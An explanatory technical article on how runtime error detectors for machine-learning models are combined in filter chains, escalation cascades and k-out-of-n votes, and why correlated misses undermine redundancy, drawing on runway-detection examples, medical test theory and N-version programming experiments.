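# Sequential and parallel redundancy in machine-learning error detectors, and why independent failure is hard to achieve

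## What error detectors do and how they can be combined

An error detector is a component that checks a machine-learning model, called the main model, while it is running and rejects the cases in which the main model is probably wrong. Engineers also call such a component a monitor or a supervisor, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), lists other names such as "safety kernel" and "safety bag". When a detector rejects an answer, it usually does not supply a correct one, so the rest of the system has to respond, for example by switching to a simpler controller, handing over to a human driver or braking.

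Error detectors are needed because a neural network has no specification, and engineers train it on examples but cannot test it in every situation it will meet. The network's own confidence is a poor guide because it can be high when the answer is wrong. A single detector also misses many errors, so engineers use several. How much the extra detectors help depends on how engineers connect them and whether they fail on the same cases.

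*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies an aircraft that uses a camera to land. A neural network receives an image from the approach and draws a box around the runway. The landing system works out the aircraft's position from the location of the box in the image, so a misplaced box gives a wrong position.

The definition of a misplaced box is partly a choice. The usual measure is the area shared by the drawn box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover. Most applications accept a value of 0.5, but Dario and colleagues require 0.7 because the task is landing an aircraft. They count the main model as wrong on an image if it fails to find the runway or draws a box that matches no runway. A stricter threshold gives a detector more errors to catch, even if the network stays the same.

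### The main families of detectors

Some detectors are plain rules on operating conditions. For the landing system, the rules describe a cone of airspace: the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll of no more than 10 degrees to either side, and so on for four other quantities. The detector takes position and attitude from other sensors and rejects any image from outside the cone. Engineers can verify a rule like this, which is its great attraction. But it does not examine the picture at all, so fog on an otherwise perfect approach gets through. (The conditions that Dario and colleagues specify do include clear weather. Their data contained no weather record, so the rule could not check it.)

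Other detectors test whether an input is out-of-distribution, or unlike the main model's training data. A simple version measures four properties of an image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the image if any of them lies in the extreme tail of the training values. A more elaborate version trains a second network to compress and rebuild images, and rejects those it rebuilds badly. Both can reject unusual images that the main model would handle correctly and miss its errors on ordinary ones. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to score detectors on the errors they catch rather than on the out-of-distribution inputs they identify.

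A third approach uses the main model's internal values or its confidence. One such detector records the values in the network's last layer before the output for detections that were correct in training, encloses those values in boxes, and rejects a new detection whose values fall outside every box. The simplest detector only sets a threshold on the confidence score. These detectors look for inputs on which the model fails, which Dario and colleagues call "out-of-model-scope". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses nearly the same name for inputs for which the network's internal representation lacks the features that its prediction is known to rely on. If the network gets the runway right without those features, the input is in scope under the first definition but out of scope under the second.

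The last family compares the main model with a second source, such as another network, a second camera or a laser scanner. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes the simplest form, in which a voter passes on the answer of two networks if they agree and returns "undecided" if they don't. The comparison fails when both networks give the same wrong answer. The networks also need to differ, because two copies of one network should give identical answers to the same image, right or wrong, so comparing them can reveal little except a hardware fault.

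No single kind of detector catches every error. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) find that tests on inputs work for obvious anomalies but less well for subtle ones, that tests on internal values reveal more but often need a lot of computing power, and that tests on outputs are limited because networks tend to be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. They conclude that engineers need to combine several kinds of test.

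### Misses, false alarms and coverage

For each image, the main model is right or wrong and the detector accepts or rejects, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below are the shares Dario and colleagues report for their internal-values detector, scaled to 1,000 runway images.

| | Main model wrong | Main model right |
|---|---|---|
| Detector rejects | 40 (errors caught) | 66 (false alarms) |
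| Detector accepts | 162 (misses) | 732 (correct outputs let through) |

A miss is an error of the main model that the detector accepts, and a false alarm is a correct output that it rejects. Coverage is either the set of the main model's errors that the detector catches or the share of its errors in that set. Here the detector catches 40 of 202 errors, or about 20 percent. It rejects only about 8 percent of the correct outputs, yet 66 of its 106 rejections are false alarms. This happens easily when the main model is usually right.

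The choice of denominator can mislead. Dario and colleagues divide by all images rather than by the errors, and report a "safety gain" of 0.040, a "residual hazard" of 0.162 and an "availability cost" of 0.066. The same detector sounds much worse when described as having a gain of 4 percent of all images than a coverage of 20 percent of errors.

The terms "true positive" and "false positive" can also be confusing because they apply to both the main model and the detector. If the runway network draws a box where there is no runway, that is a false positive of the network. If the detector then rejects the image, the rejection is a true positive of the detector. Using "miss" and "false alarm" only for the detector avoids this confusion.

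When there is more than one detector, coverage has to include which errors each detector catches as well as the percentage it catches. Two detectors that each catch 40 errors might catch the same 40, in which case the second adds nothing, or they might catch 80 between them. Each detector's percentage is the same in both cases.

### Three ways to combine detectors

In a filter chain, the detectors stand one behind another and a rejection by any of them is final. Dario and colleagues build one for the runway system:

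1. A rule checks the aircraft's position and attitude. If the aircraft is outside the landing cone, the system discards the image.
2. A test of image properties receives the images that remain and discards the out-of-distribution ones.
3. The main model runs and draws its box.
4. A detector checks the main model's internal values and discards the result if they look abnormal.

Each stage receives only what the earlier stages have accepted, so an output reaches the landing system only if every stage accepts it. An error gets through only if all the detectors miss it, but a single false alarm is enough to lose a good output. The order of the stages is mostly practical. The first two checks do not need the main model, so putting them first avoids running the model on images they reject. If each detector's decision depends only on the current case, reordering the stages changes the amount of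 computation but not which outputs are accepted.

An escalation cascade also runs in sequence, but the first detector checks everything and the second checks only what the first flags. Suppose the runway system starts with a quick threshold check on the main model's confidence. Images that pass go straight to the landing system, and the rest go to a slower detector, perhaps a large network that examines the runway at higher resolution, which either confirms the rejection or clears the output. The second detector makes the final decision on flagged images. The first detector's acceptance is also final, so an error it misses never reaches the better detector.

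Running a second check only where the first raises a doubt saves resources and reduces false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a system that is very uncertain can bring in a higher-resolution sensor that takes too much time or energy for regular use. Their system makes a new prediction instead of judging the old one, but it has the same weakness, because errors that raise no doubt at the first check are never checked again.

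With parallel detectors and a vote, every detector receives the same case, none receives the others' results, and a rule combines their verdicts into one decision. The usual rule is a k-out-of-n vote, which rejects when at least k of the n detectors reject. With three detectors on the runway image, k = 2 is a majority vote. Some rules instead give better detectors more weight, and Schotschneider and colleagues describe a traffic-sign system in which another model combines the outputs of several detectors.

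With k = 1, one rejection is enough, so the vote gives the same result as a filter chain of the same detectors. With k = n, all the detectors must reject, as in an escalation cascade. The rejection rule therefore determines which errors get caught, and whether the detectors run one after another or side by side makes little difference by itself.

Suppose the runway model is wrong on ten images, numbered 1 to 10. Detector A catches the errors on images 1 to 4, and detector B catches those on images 3 to 6. A filter chain catches all six of these errors, while an escalation cascade catches only the two on images 3 and 4. If B instead catches the errors on images 5 to 8, the filter chain catches eight errors and the cascade catches none, because each detector clears the errors that the other flags.

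A filter chain relies on disjunct detection, where each detector catches different errors, so their shares of caught errors add up. The chain can still be useful if the detectors overlap somewhat, but detecting the same error more than once is wasted effort. An escalation cascade needs a first detector that flags nearly all errors, even if it also raises false alarms, and a second that can tell the false alarms from the real errors.

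A majority vote among three detectors catches an error only if at least two of them catch it, so perfectly disjunct detectors would be useless in it. It requires that each detector catch most errors and that the detectors make their mistakes on different images, so that the other two can outvote the one that is wrong. The verdicts of such detectors are partly independent. In the ideal case, called failure independence, one detector's miss makes another's neither more nor less likely. Independence is a weaker condition than disjunct detection, since independent detectors will catch some of the same errors by chance.

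### Two meanings of "parallel"

Reliability engineers use "series" and "parallel" to describe which parts of a system must work for the whole system to work, and they show this in a reliability block diagram. The terms don't describe how data flows, so a reader used to that meaning can easily mistake one structure for the other. Lundteigen and Rausand (2015), in *Reliability of Safety-Critical Systems*, define a series structure as one that functions only if all of its items function, and a parallel structure as one that functions if at least one item does.

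Shutdown valves are the classic example. Two normally open valves sit one after the other in the same pipe and close in an emergency. Either valve can stop the flow on its own, so for that purpose they form a parallel structure, even though they are physically in series. A reliability course by Castanier includes two safety valves in this arrangement as an exercise. PTC's *Reliability Block Diagrams* explains that a block diagram need not follow the physical connection of the parts, and that a system with several functions may need several diagrams.

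In a filter chain, data passes through the detectors in sequence, like water through two valves in a pipe. The chain is a parallel structure for catching errors, because one working detector is enough to stop an error. It is a series structure for letting correct outputs through, because every detector has to accept them. A cascade is the reverse, with a series structure for catching errors and a parallel structure for letting correct outputs through.

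| Arrangement | To catch an error | To let a correct output through |
|---|---|---|
| Filter chain | One detector must reject (parallel) | All must accept (series) |
| Escalation cascade | All must reject (series) | One must accept (parallel) |
| k-out-of-n vote | At least k must reject | At least n − k + 1 must accept |

Some machine-learning papers also use "parallel" in the reliability sense. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, discuss self-driving cars in which any one of several networks can trigger the detection of a pedestrian or other road user. They describe the networks as working in parallel and count the system as failed only when all of them are wrong at once. Schotschneider and colleagues use "in parallel" to mean only that a monitor runs alongside a neural network, so the term applies even to a single detector.

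PTC notes that the events in a reliability block diagram must be totally independent of each other, and this assumption carries over when the diagram is used for error detectors. The condition is hard to meet in machine learning. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists the difficulty of demonstrating independence between redundant solutions among the reasons why such systems are hard to monitor. Multiplying the miss rates of three parallel detectors, as one would for three unrelated valves, therefore requires evidence that they do not miss the same images.

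## Theory: what each arrangement catches, misses and wrongly rejects

### The joint miss rate of a filter chain

The joint miss rate of a filter chain is the share of errors that all its detectors miss. For detectors A, B and C in that order, the chain rule of probability gives it exactly:

joint miss rate = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

All three probabilities concern only the main model's errors. The factor for B is its miss rate on the errors that A missed, which may differ from its ordinary miss rate because those errors may be harder for B than the rest. If the detectors fail independently, the two rates are equal, and the joint miss rate is the product of the detectors' ordinary miss rates. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses this product for layers of defence against network attacks and states the assumption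 of independence.

Suppose the main model makes 100 errors. A catches 80 of them, B catches 80, and 72 errors are in both sets.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| A misses | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The chain lets 12 of 100 errors through, whereas multiplying the two 20 percent miss rates would give 4. A separate test of B would correctly show that it catches 80 percent of all errors, but the chain benefits from B only on the 20 errors that A misses. B catches 8 of those, or 40 percent. A has already stopped the other 72 errors that B would catch.

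Doctors face the same problem when they give a patient two tests for one disease. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it detects, which corresponds to a detector's coverage. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. In a filter chain, the second detector runs only on items the first did not flag, which correspond to the people who tested negative.

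In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of checks on AI agents' actions, Yang (2026) converts the joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent detectors. The formula divides the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the detectors' miss rates. For the example above, this gives ln 0.12 / ln 0.20, or about 1.3, whereas two independent detectors would score 2. Improving one detector's coverage does not necessarily raise this number. When Yang added rules to one check, its miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that the other checks had missed.

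### Nested, independent and disjunct coverage

Now suppose A catches 50 of the 100 errors and B catches 40. Together they catch between 50 and 90, depending on how many errors both catch.

| Relation between A and B | Both catch | At least one catches | Both miss | B catches, of the 50 that A misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested (A also catches everything B catches) | 40 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Independent | 20 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
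| Disjunct | 0 | 90 | 10 | 40 |

The worst case is nested coverage, where the best detector already catches every error that the others catch. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, proves that the joint miss rate can never exceed the lowest miss rate of any single detector, because the errors that every detector misses are a subset of those that the best detector misses. Adding even a poor detector to a chain therefore never lets more errors through, although it may add false alarms. This bound holds whether or not the detectors fail independently, but the much lower figure from multiplying their miss rates requires independence, which Eslamimehr calls "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact".

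A disjunct pair of detectors, which never catch the same error, catches more errors than an independent pair with the same individual catch rates. If the detectors catch shares a and b of the errors, an independent pair catches a + b − ab and a disjunct pair catches a + b. The difference, ab, is the share that both independent detectors catch by chance, here 20 errors out of 100. Disjunct detectors are not independent, because B is more likely to catch an error if A misses it. B catches 40 of the 50 errors that A misses, or 80 percent, compared with 40 percent of all errors.

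Some medical tests show this negative dependence. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* compares a PCR test for the coronavirus with a test for antibodies against it. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then the PCR test may well be negative because the infection has cleared, so each test tends to detect people the other misses. To build two error detectors that complement each other in this way, a designer needs to know in advance what kinds of error the main model makes and which detector responds to each kind.

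Disjunct detection is also possible only for weak detectors. If A and B each catch 60 of 100 errors, their catches total 120, so both must catch at least 20 of the same errors. Two detectors that each catch more than half of the errors cannot be disjunct, and ten disjunct detectors can catch at most 10 percent each on average.

Strong detectors instead need misses that don't overlap. If two detectors each catch 80 of 100 errors, they must share at least 60. If they share exactly 60, each catches all 20 that the other misses, and nothing gets through. If they share 64, as expected if they fail independently, 4 get through. In the example at the start they shared 72 and let 12 through, so a modest increase in shared catches, from 64 to 72, triples the number of errors that both miss.

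### What the order of the stages changes

With fixed thresholds, a filter chain rejects the same cases as a 1-out-of-n vote, whatever the order of the detectors and whether or not they are independent. *Joint Cascade Optimization Using A Product Of Boosted Classifiers* describes a chain of image classifiers as "a lazy evaluation of the conjunction" of their responses, because the chain stops at the first rejection, which settles the combined verdict.

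Order does affect how many errors each detector appears to catch. In the example with 80 catches each, if A runs first, A appears to catch 80 errors and B appears to catch 8. If B runs first, the figures are reversed, though the total is still 88. Because these counts depend on order, the number of rejections at each stage of a running chain cannot show which detector is better.

In practice, order matters because it affects how much computation the detectors need. *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a chain of 32 classifiers that finds faces by examining millions of small windows in images. Running every stage takes over 80,000 operations, but the system used an average of 270 processor instructions per window because nearly all windows contain no face and the fast early stages can discard them. One simple classifier, which needs about 60 instructions, removes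 60 percent of the windows without a face and loses fewer than 1 percent of the faces.

Error detectors save less time this way, because the main model is usually right and most outputs go through every stage. Suppose a quick test takes 1 millisecond and rejects 5 percent of images, while a slow test takes 20 milliseconds and rejects 10 percent. Running the quick test first takes an average of 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20 milliseconds per image. Running the slow test first takes 20 + 0.90 × 1 = 20.9, and running both on every image takes 21. With two detectors, the faster order always starts with the one that takes less time per rejected case. In medicine, as *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* points out, the possible harm of each test matters too, so a doctor may prefer to leave an invasive test until last.

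A chain can also be slower than a vote. With enough hardware, detectors that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, here 20 milliseconds. In a chain, an accepted image goes through both tests in turn, which takes 21 milliseconds. If both tests were slow, the chain would take 40 milliseconds and the vote still 20. The delay falls mainly on correct outputs, because they go through every stage.

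Finally, the order of the stages determines what data is available for building the later ones. If engineers build A first and train B only on cases that A accepts, B's training set contains 20 of the 100 errors in the example. These are the errors B needs to catch, so training on them makes B less likely to duplicate A. But with only 20 examples, B may learn accidental features of them.

A less drastic method keeps all the examples but gives more weight to the difficult ones. Viola and Jones use AdaBoost, a learning procedure that combines many simple rules into one classifier. After each round, it increases the weight of the examples that the latest rule got wrong, so they count for more in choosing the next rule.

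Engineers can choose B's threshold on the remaining cases as well, for instance to keep false alarms within a limit. Once training is finished and the thresholds are fixed, the order in which the detectors run again has no effect on the verdicts. B may behave strangely on cases that A rejects, because its training included none of them, but A's rejection already settles those cases. In a majority vote, A's rejection alone would not settle them, so a detector built for the end of a chain may be a poor member of a voting panel.

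### Misses and false alarms in a vote

Let each of n independent detectors have a miss rate of p and a false-alarm rate of f. A k-out-of-n vote misses an error if fewer than k detectors catch it, and raises a false alarm if at least k reject a correct output:

miss rate = sum of C(n, j) × (1 − p)^j × p^(n − j), for j from 0 to k − 1

false-alarm rate = sum of C(n, j) × f^j × (1 − f)^(n − j), for j from k to n

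Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j detectors out of n. When one rejection is enough, the formulas reduce to pⁿ for misses and 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ for false alarms. For a 2-out-of-3 vote they give 3p²(1 − p) + p³ and 3f²(1 − f) + f³.

The table uses p = 10 percent and f = 5 percent. The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 images of which the main model gets 200 wrong, about the same proportion as in the runway system.

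| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Misses per 1,000 images | False alarms per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 5% | 20 | 40 |
| 1-out-of-3 | 0.1% | 14.3% | 0.2 | 114 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 3-out-of-3 | 27.1% | 0.01% | 54 | 0.1 |

Raising k always reduces false alarms and increases misses. Gottschalk and colleagues use k to control this trade-off in pedestrian detection, because when one network is enough to report a pedestrian, adding networks is likely to produce more false reports. The majority vote stands out in the table because it produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single detector.

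That advantage depends on good detectors, because a majority vote reduces misses only if each detector catches more than half of the errors. The internal-values detector in the runway system catches about 20 percent. Three independent detectors of that quality would miss 90 percent of errors under a majority vote, compared with 80 percent for one alone and 51 percent in a filter chain. Weak detectors therefore work better in a chain, as long as the system can tolerate the false alarms.

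### The voter of Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay

*Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications* (Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay, 2024) proposes a voting scheme for neural networks in self-driving cars. Three detectors check for out-of-distribution inputs and send yes-or-no verdicts to a voter, which applies either a 1-out-of-3 or a 2-out-of-3 rule.

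They suggest three sources for the verdicts:

- A reject class is an extra output that the main model learns to choose when an input resembles nothing it knows.
- An isolation forest splits data at random with many decision trees. Unusual inputs end up on their own after few splits.
- A local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around an input with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours.

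In the example design, an isolation forest or local outlier factor reads the main model's intermediate layers, and reject classes provide the other verdicts. The design excludes the main model's confidence score because it gives the voter no separate verdict to count. Methods that estimate uncertainty by running one network repeatedly or several networks might qualify if further processing turns their results into verdicts.

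Pitale and colleagues recommend the 1-out-of-3 rule where a missed unusual input is unacceptable, and the 2-out-of-3 (majority) rule where needless interruptions are a serious problem. They list a high miss rate as the majority rule's drawback. It does miss more than the 1-out-of-3 rule, but with good independent detectors it misses less than any one of them alone. In their example of majority voting, two detectors accept an input, one strongly flags it, and the system treats it as out-of-distribution. A majority rule would accept that input, so the example describes either a 1-out-of-3 vote or one that gives more weight to a strong warning.

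The design relies on the detectors being diverse, and the main reason to expect diversity is that they use different mathematical formulas. Detectors with different formulas can still miss the same input, particularly when they work on the internal values of one network. Pitale and colleagues leave a detailed study of the diversity claims and all experiments with the combined detectors to future work. Without measured miss rates and overlaps, no one can know whether the voter would perform anything like the rows in the table above.

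### Adding correlation

A correlation coefficient, written ρ, describes how far two detectors' misses coincide beyond chance. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the detectors miss exactly the same errors. For detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, both Eslamimehr and Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, give the formula

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

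With equal miss rates this becomes p² + ρp(1 − p). If p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.027, or 3.7 percent, compared with 1 percent if the detectors failed independently. In the example where each detector catches 80 errors, 72 of them in common, ρ is 0.5.

For a positive correlation ρ, suppose B copies A's verdict on a share ρ of the errors and the two are independent on the rest. The joint miss rate is then ρp + (1 − ρ)p², which is the same formula rearranged. Real detectors needn't work like this, but the example shows why even a moderate correlation raises the joint miss rate so much. At ρ = 0.3, there is in effect only one detector on 30 percent of the errors.

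Dividing the joint miss rate by p gives B's miss rate on the errors that A misses, p + ρ(1 − p), which is never below ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, B misses at least 30 percent of what A lets through, however low their individual miss rates are. If each detector's miss rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and the detectors fail independently, the joint miss rate falls a hundredfold, from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. If the correlation stays at 0.3, the joint miss rate falls only about twelvefold, from 3.7 percent to 0.31 percent, which is 31 times the rate under independence.

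A correlation is hard to interpret without the two miss rates. In the nested example, A catches 50 errors and B catches only 40 of the same ones, so B adds nothing to the chain. Yet ρ is only 0.82, and it cannot reach 1 because B misses ten errors that A catches. Yang therefore reports each correlation beside the highest value that the two miss rates allow.

With three or more detectors, knowing how often each one fails and how often each pair fails together is not enough to determine how often they all fail together. Li constructs two cases in which each of three components fails half the time, each pair fails together 27 percent of the time, and every pairwise correlation is 0.08. All three fail together 4 percent of the time in one case and 27 percent in the other. If the failures were independent, the figure would be 12.5 percent. If the components were detectors in a filter chain, one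 chain would let through almost seven times as many errors as the other, and engineers would have to count the errors that pass all three detectors to find the difference.

Many detectors can fail together because of a shared cause, such as a fault in training data they all use. Eslamimehr models this as a common failure that occurs with probability γ, and assumes the detectors are otherwise independent. In the worst case, all the detectors miss whenever the common failure occurs, and the joint miss rate is γ plus (1 − γ) times the product of their ordinary miss rates. If γ is 1 percent and three detectors otherwise miss 10 percent each, the joint miss rate is 1.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent without the common failure. Ten such detectors would still miss about 1 percent, because once the product is small, the rate can fall much further only if the common failure becomes less likely.

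### When dependence helps

Positive dependence raises a filter chain's miss rate because the chain fails only if all its detectors miss. But it lowers the failure rate of a system that fails if any one part does. Li studies such a system, a language model that monitors network traffic by first classifying it and then identifying the variant of any attack. A mistake at either step makes the final result wrong.

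Li gives a theorem that covers both situations. If failures are positively associated, the probability that at least one part fails is no higher than under independence, and the probability that all parts fail is no lower. Positive association leaves the average number of failures unchanged but concentrates them in fewer cases, so fewer cases have at least one failure and more have several.

In Li's numerical example, two steps each fail 5 percent of the time, and their failures have a correlation of 0.298, the average measured in the traffic system. The figures below are for 10,000 cases.

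| | At least one step fails | Both steps fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 975 | 25 |
| Correlation 0.298 | 833 | 167 |

Each row adds up to 1,000, the total number of failures. The correlation reduces the cases with at least one failure by 15 percent and makes joint failures 6.7 times as common. The joint-failure column illustrates the theorem and is not a separate experiment, because Li did not run the two steps as a redundant pair.

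The theorem needs a stronger condition than positive correlation between each pair. In the three-component example above, every pair is positively correlated, but in one of the two cases the probability that at least one component fails is 96 percent, higher than the 87.5 percent expected under independence.

An escalation cascade also misses an error if any one of its stages misses it. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, which discusses tests for tropical diseases, gives the sensitivity of such a sequence as the product of the two tests' sensitivities. If the first test detects 95 percent of sick people and the second 80 percent, the sequence detects 76 percent, fewer than either test alone. Positive dependence can raise this to 80 percent, when the first test flags everyone whom the second would detect. The smallest possible overlap between the two groups detected would lower it to 75 percent.

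That range is narrow because the first test is so sensitive. If two detectors each catch 60 percent of errors, a cascade could catch between 20 and 60 percent, and would catch 36 percent if the detectors were independent. A cascade with a weak first stage therefore depends heavily on the two detectors catching the same errors, which a filter chain should avoid.

False alarms follow the reverse pattern. Dependence between the detectors' false alarms reduces the total in a filter chain, where any one detector can raise a false alarm, and increases it in a cascade, where both detectors must make the same one. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, includes formulas with separate covariance terms for infected and healthy animals. The equivalent for error detectors is to measure dependence separately on the main model's errors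 and on its correct outputs. A single correlation over all verdicts would mix the two, and would be high for any pair of accurate detectors because both reject errors and accept correct outputs.

With three detectors, the effect depends on the voting rule. The next table keeps the 10 percent miss rate and 5 percent false-alarm rate. It compares independent detectors with detectors that all give the same verdict on a random 30 percent of cases and are independent on the rest, so every pair has a correlation of 0.3.

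| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-3 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| 2-out-of-3 | 2.8% | 5.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 3-out-of-3 | 27.1% | 22.0% | 0.01% | 1.5% |

When the detectors are correlated, the majority vote misses more errors and raises more false alarms. The 1-out-of-3 rule raises slightly fewer false alarms, but its misses become 31 times as frequent. With independent detectors, the majority vote missed 28 times as many errors as the 1-out-of-3 rule, which might justify the 1-out-of-3 rule's many false alarms. With correlated detectors, the 1-out-of-3 rule misses 3.1 percent of errors compared with 5.0 percent for the majority vote, and still raises almost six times as many false alarms. An engineer who assumes independence could easily choose the wrong rule.

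Checking the assumption takes a lot of data, because joint misses are rare if the detectors work well. Li shows that the number of cases needed for a good chance of observing even one joint failure is roughly inversely proportional to the joint failure rate, and that no statistical method can improve much on this. If three detectors had a joint miss rate of 0.1 percent, engineers would need about 3,000 errors of the main model for a 95 percent chance of seeing one joint miss. If the main model is wrong on a fifth of images, that takes about 15,000 labelled images, and more if it is more accurate.

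## Theory: why detectors built separately miss the same inputs

### N-version programming and its test

Software engineers faced the problem of shared failures long before anyone built error detectors for neural networks. In 1977, Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen described N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run in parallel on the same input, and a voter outputs the majority answer. Avizienis and Chen hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so the other versions could outvote the wrong one.

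Avizienis called this the "fundamental conjecture" of the method, and engineers relied on it in working systems. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Some advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, since voting would make up the difference. Language models have made extra versions easy to write, as *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code blog, 2026) points out, and this has renewed interest in the method.

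Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the conjecture on 27 programs written by students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program, written for a simple anti-missile system, read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project among themselves. They accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests, and used a different 200 for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had passed through several million tests.

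The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, when independent failures would have produced fewer than one such input in the whole million. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

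About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and these failures were nested, in the sense used for detectors, because the first program also failed on all 37 inputs that defeated the second.

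Voting still helped. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one per million.

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own project, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. Their critics had not published the failure rates needed to check for this.

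The reply also cites a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, later published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The team, which included one of the critics, used a development method close to the one the critics used and also found that the programs did not fail independently. This answers the complaint about classroom methods fairly well, although students wrote the programs in all of these experiments and nobody knows how far the size of the effect carries over to other software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

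### The difficulty function

The students' programs failed together even though the students did not copy from each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is likely to make any program fail, whoever wrote it.

The same argument applies to error detectors. One way of building them, such as training a certain kind of network on images from a certain source, could produce many different detectors, depending on which images the engineers happen to collect and on random choices during training. For each error x of the main model, the difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a detector drawn at random from these possible detectors misses x. Eckhardt and Lee call θ(x) the "intensity" of coincident errors.

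Suppose engineers build two detectors separately in this way. On one particular error x, the detectors fail independently, so both miss it with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². To get the joint miss rate over all errors, one takes the average of θ(x)². The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

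The average of θ is the miss rate of a single detector, and its square is what an engineer gets by multiplying the two detectors' miss rates. The actual joint miss rate exceeds that square by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every error is equally difficult to detect. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes the detectors miss the same errors more often than they would if they failed independently.

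Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is chosen at random and applies to both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The increase comes from the shared condition, since neither coin affects the other.

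With detectors the difference can be much larger. Suppose the runway network makes 1,000 errors, 900 of them ordinary and 100 on snow-covered runways. Each ordinary error has a difficulty of 0.01, and each snow error has a difficulty of 0.6. The table gives the average number of errors that pass a filter chain.

| Detectors in the chain | Ordinary errors missed | Snow errors missed | Total missed | Total if independent |
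|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 60 | 69 | 69 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 36 | 36.1 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 0.3 |
| 6 | almost 0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | almost 0 |

One detector misses 6.9 percent of the errors, and when a second is added, 3.6 percent still get past both. If the two failed independently, only 0.5 percent would, and it takes six detectors to reach that level. Of the 69 errors that the first detector misses, 60 are snow errors, and the second detector misses 60 percent of those. The second detector therefore misses about 52 percent of the errors that the first one misses, although it misses only 6.9 percent of all errors.

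The correlation between the two detectors' misses is the variance of θ divided by the product of θ's average and one minus that average. Here it is 0.49, even though the engineers who built the detectors had no contact with each other.

Differences in difficulty between inputs can limit the benefit of redundancy even when programs rarely fail. Eckhardt and Lee consider a hypothetical population of programs that fail on only 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. On almost 99 percent of inputs none of the programs fails, and even on the hardest inputs only 10 percent of them do. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude. Because difficulty varies, the vote cuts it by about two orders of magnitude, and a failure rate below one in a billion requires seventeen programs instead of five.

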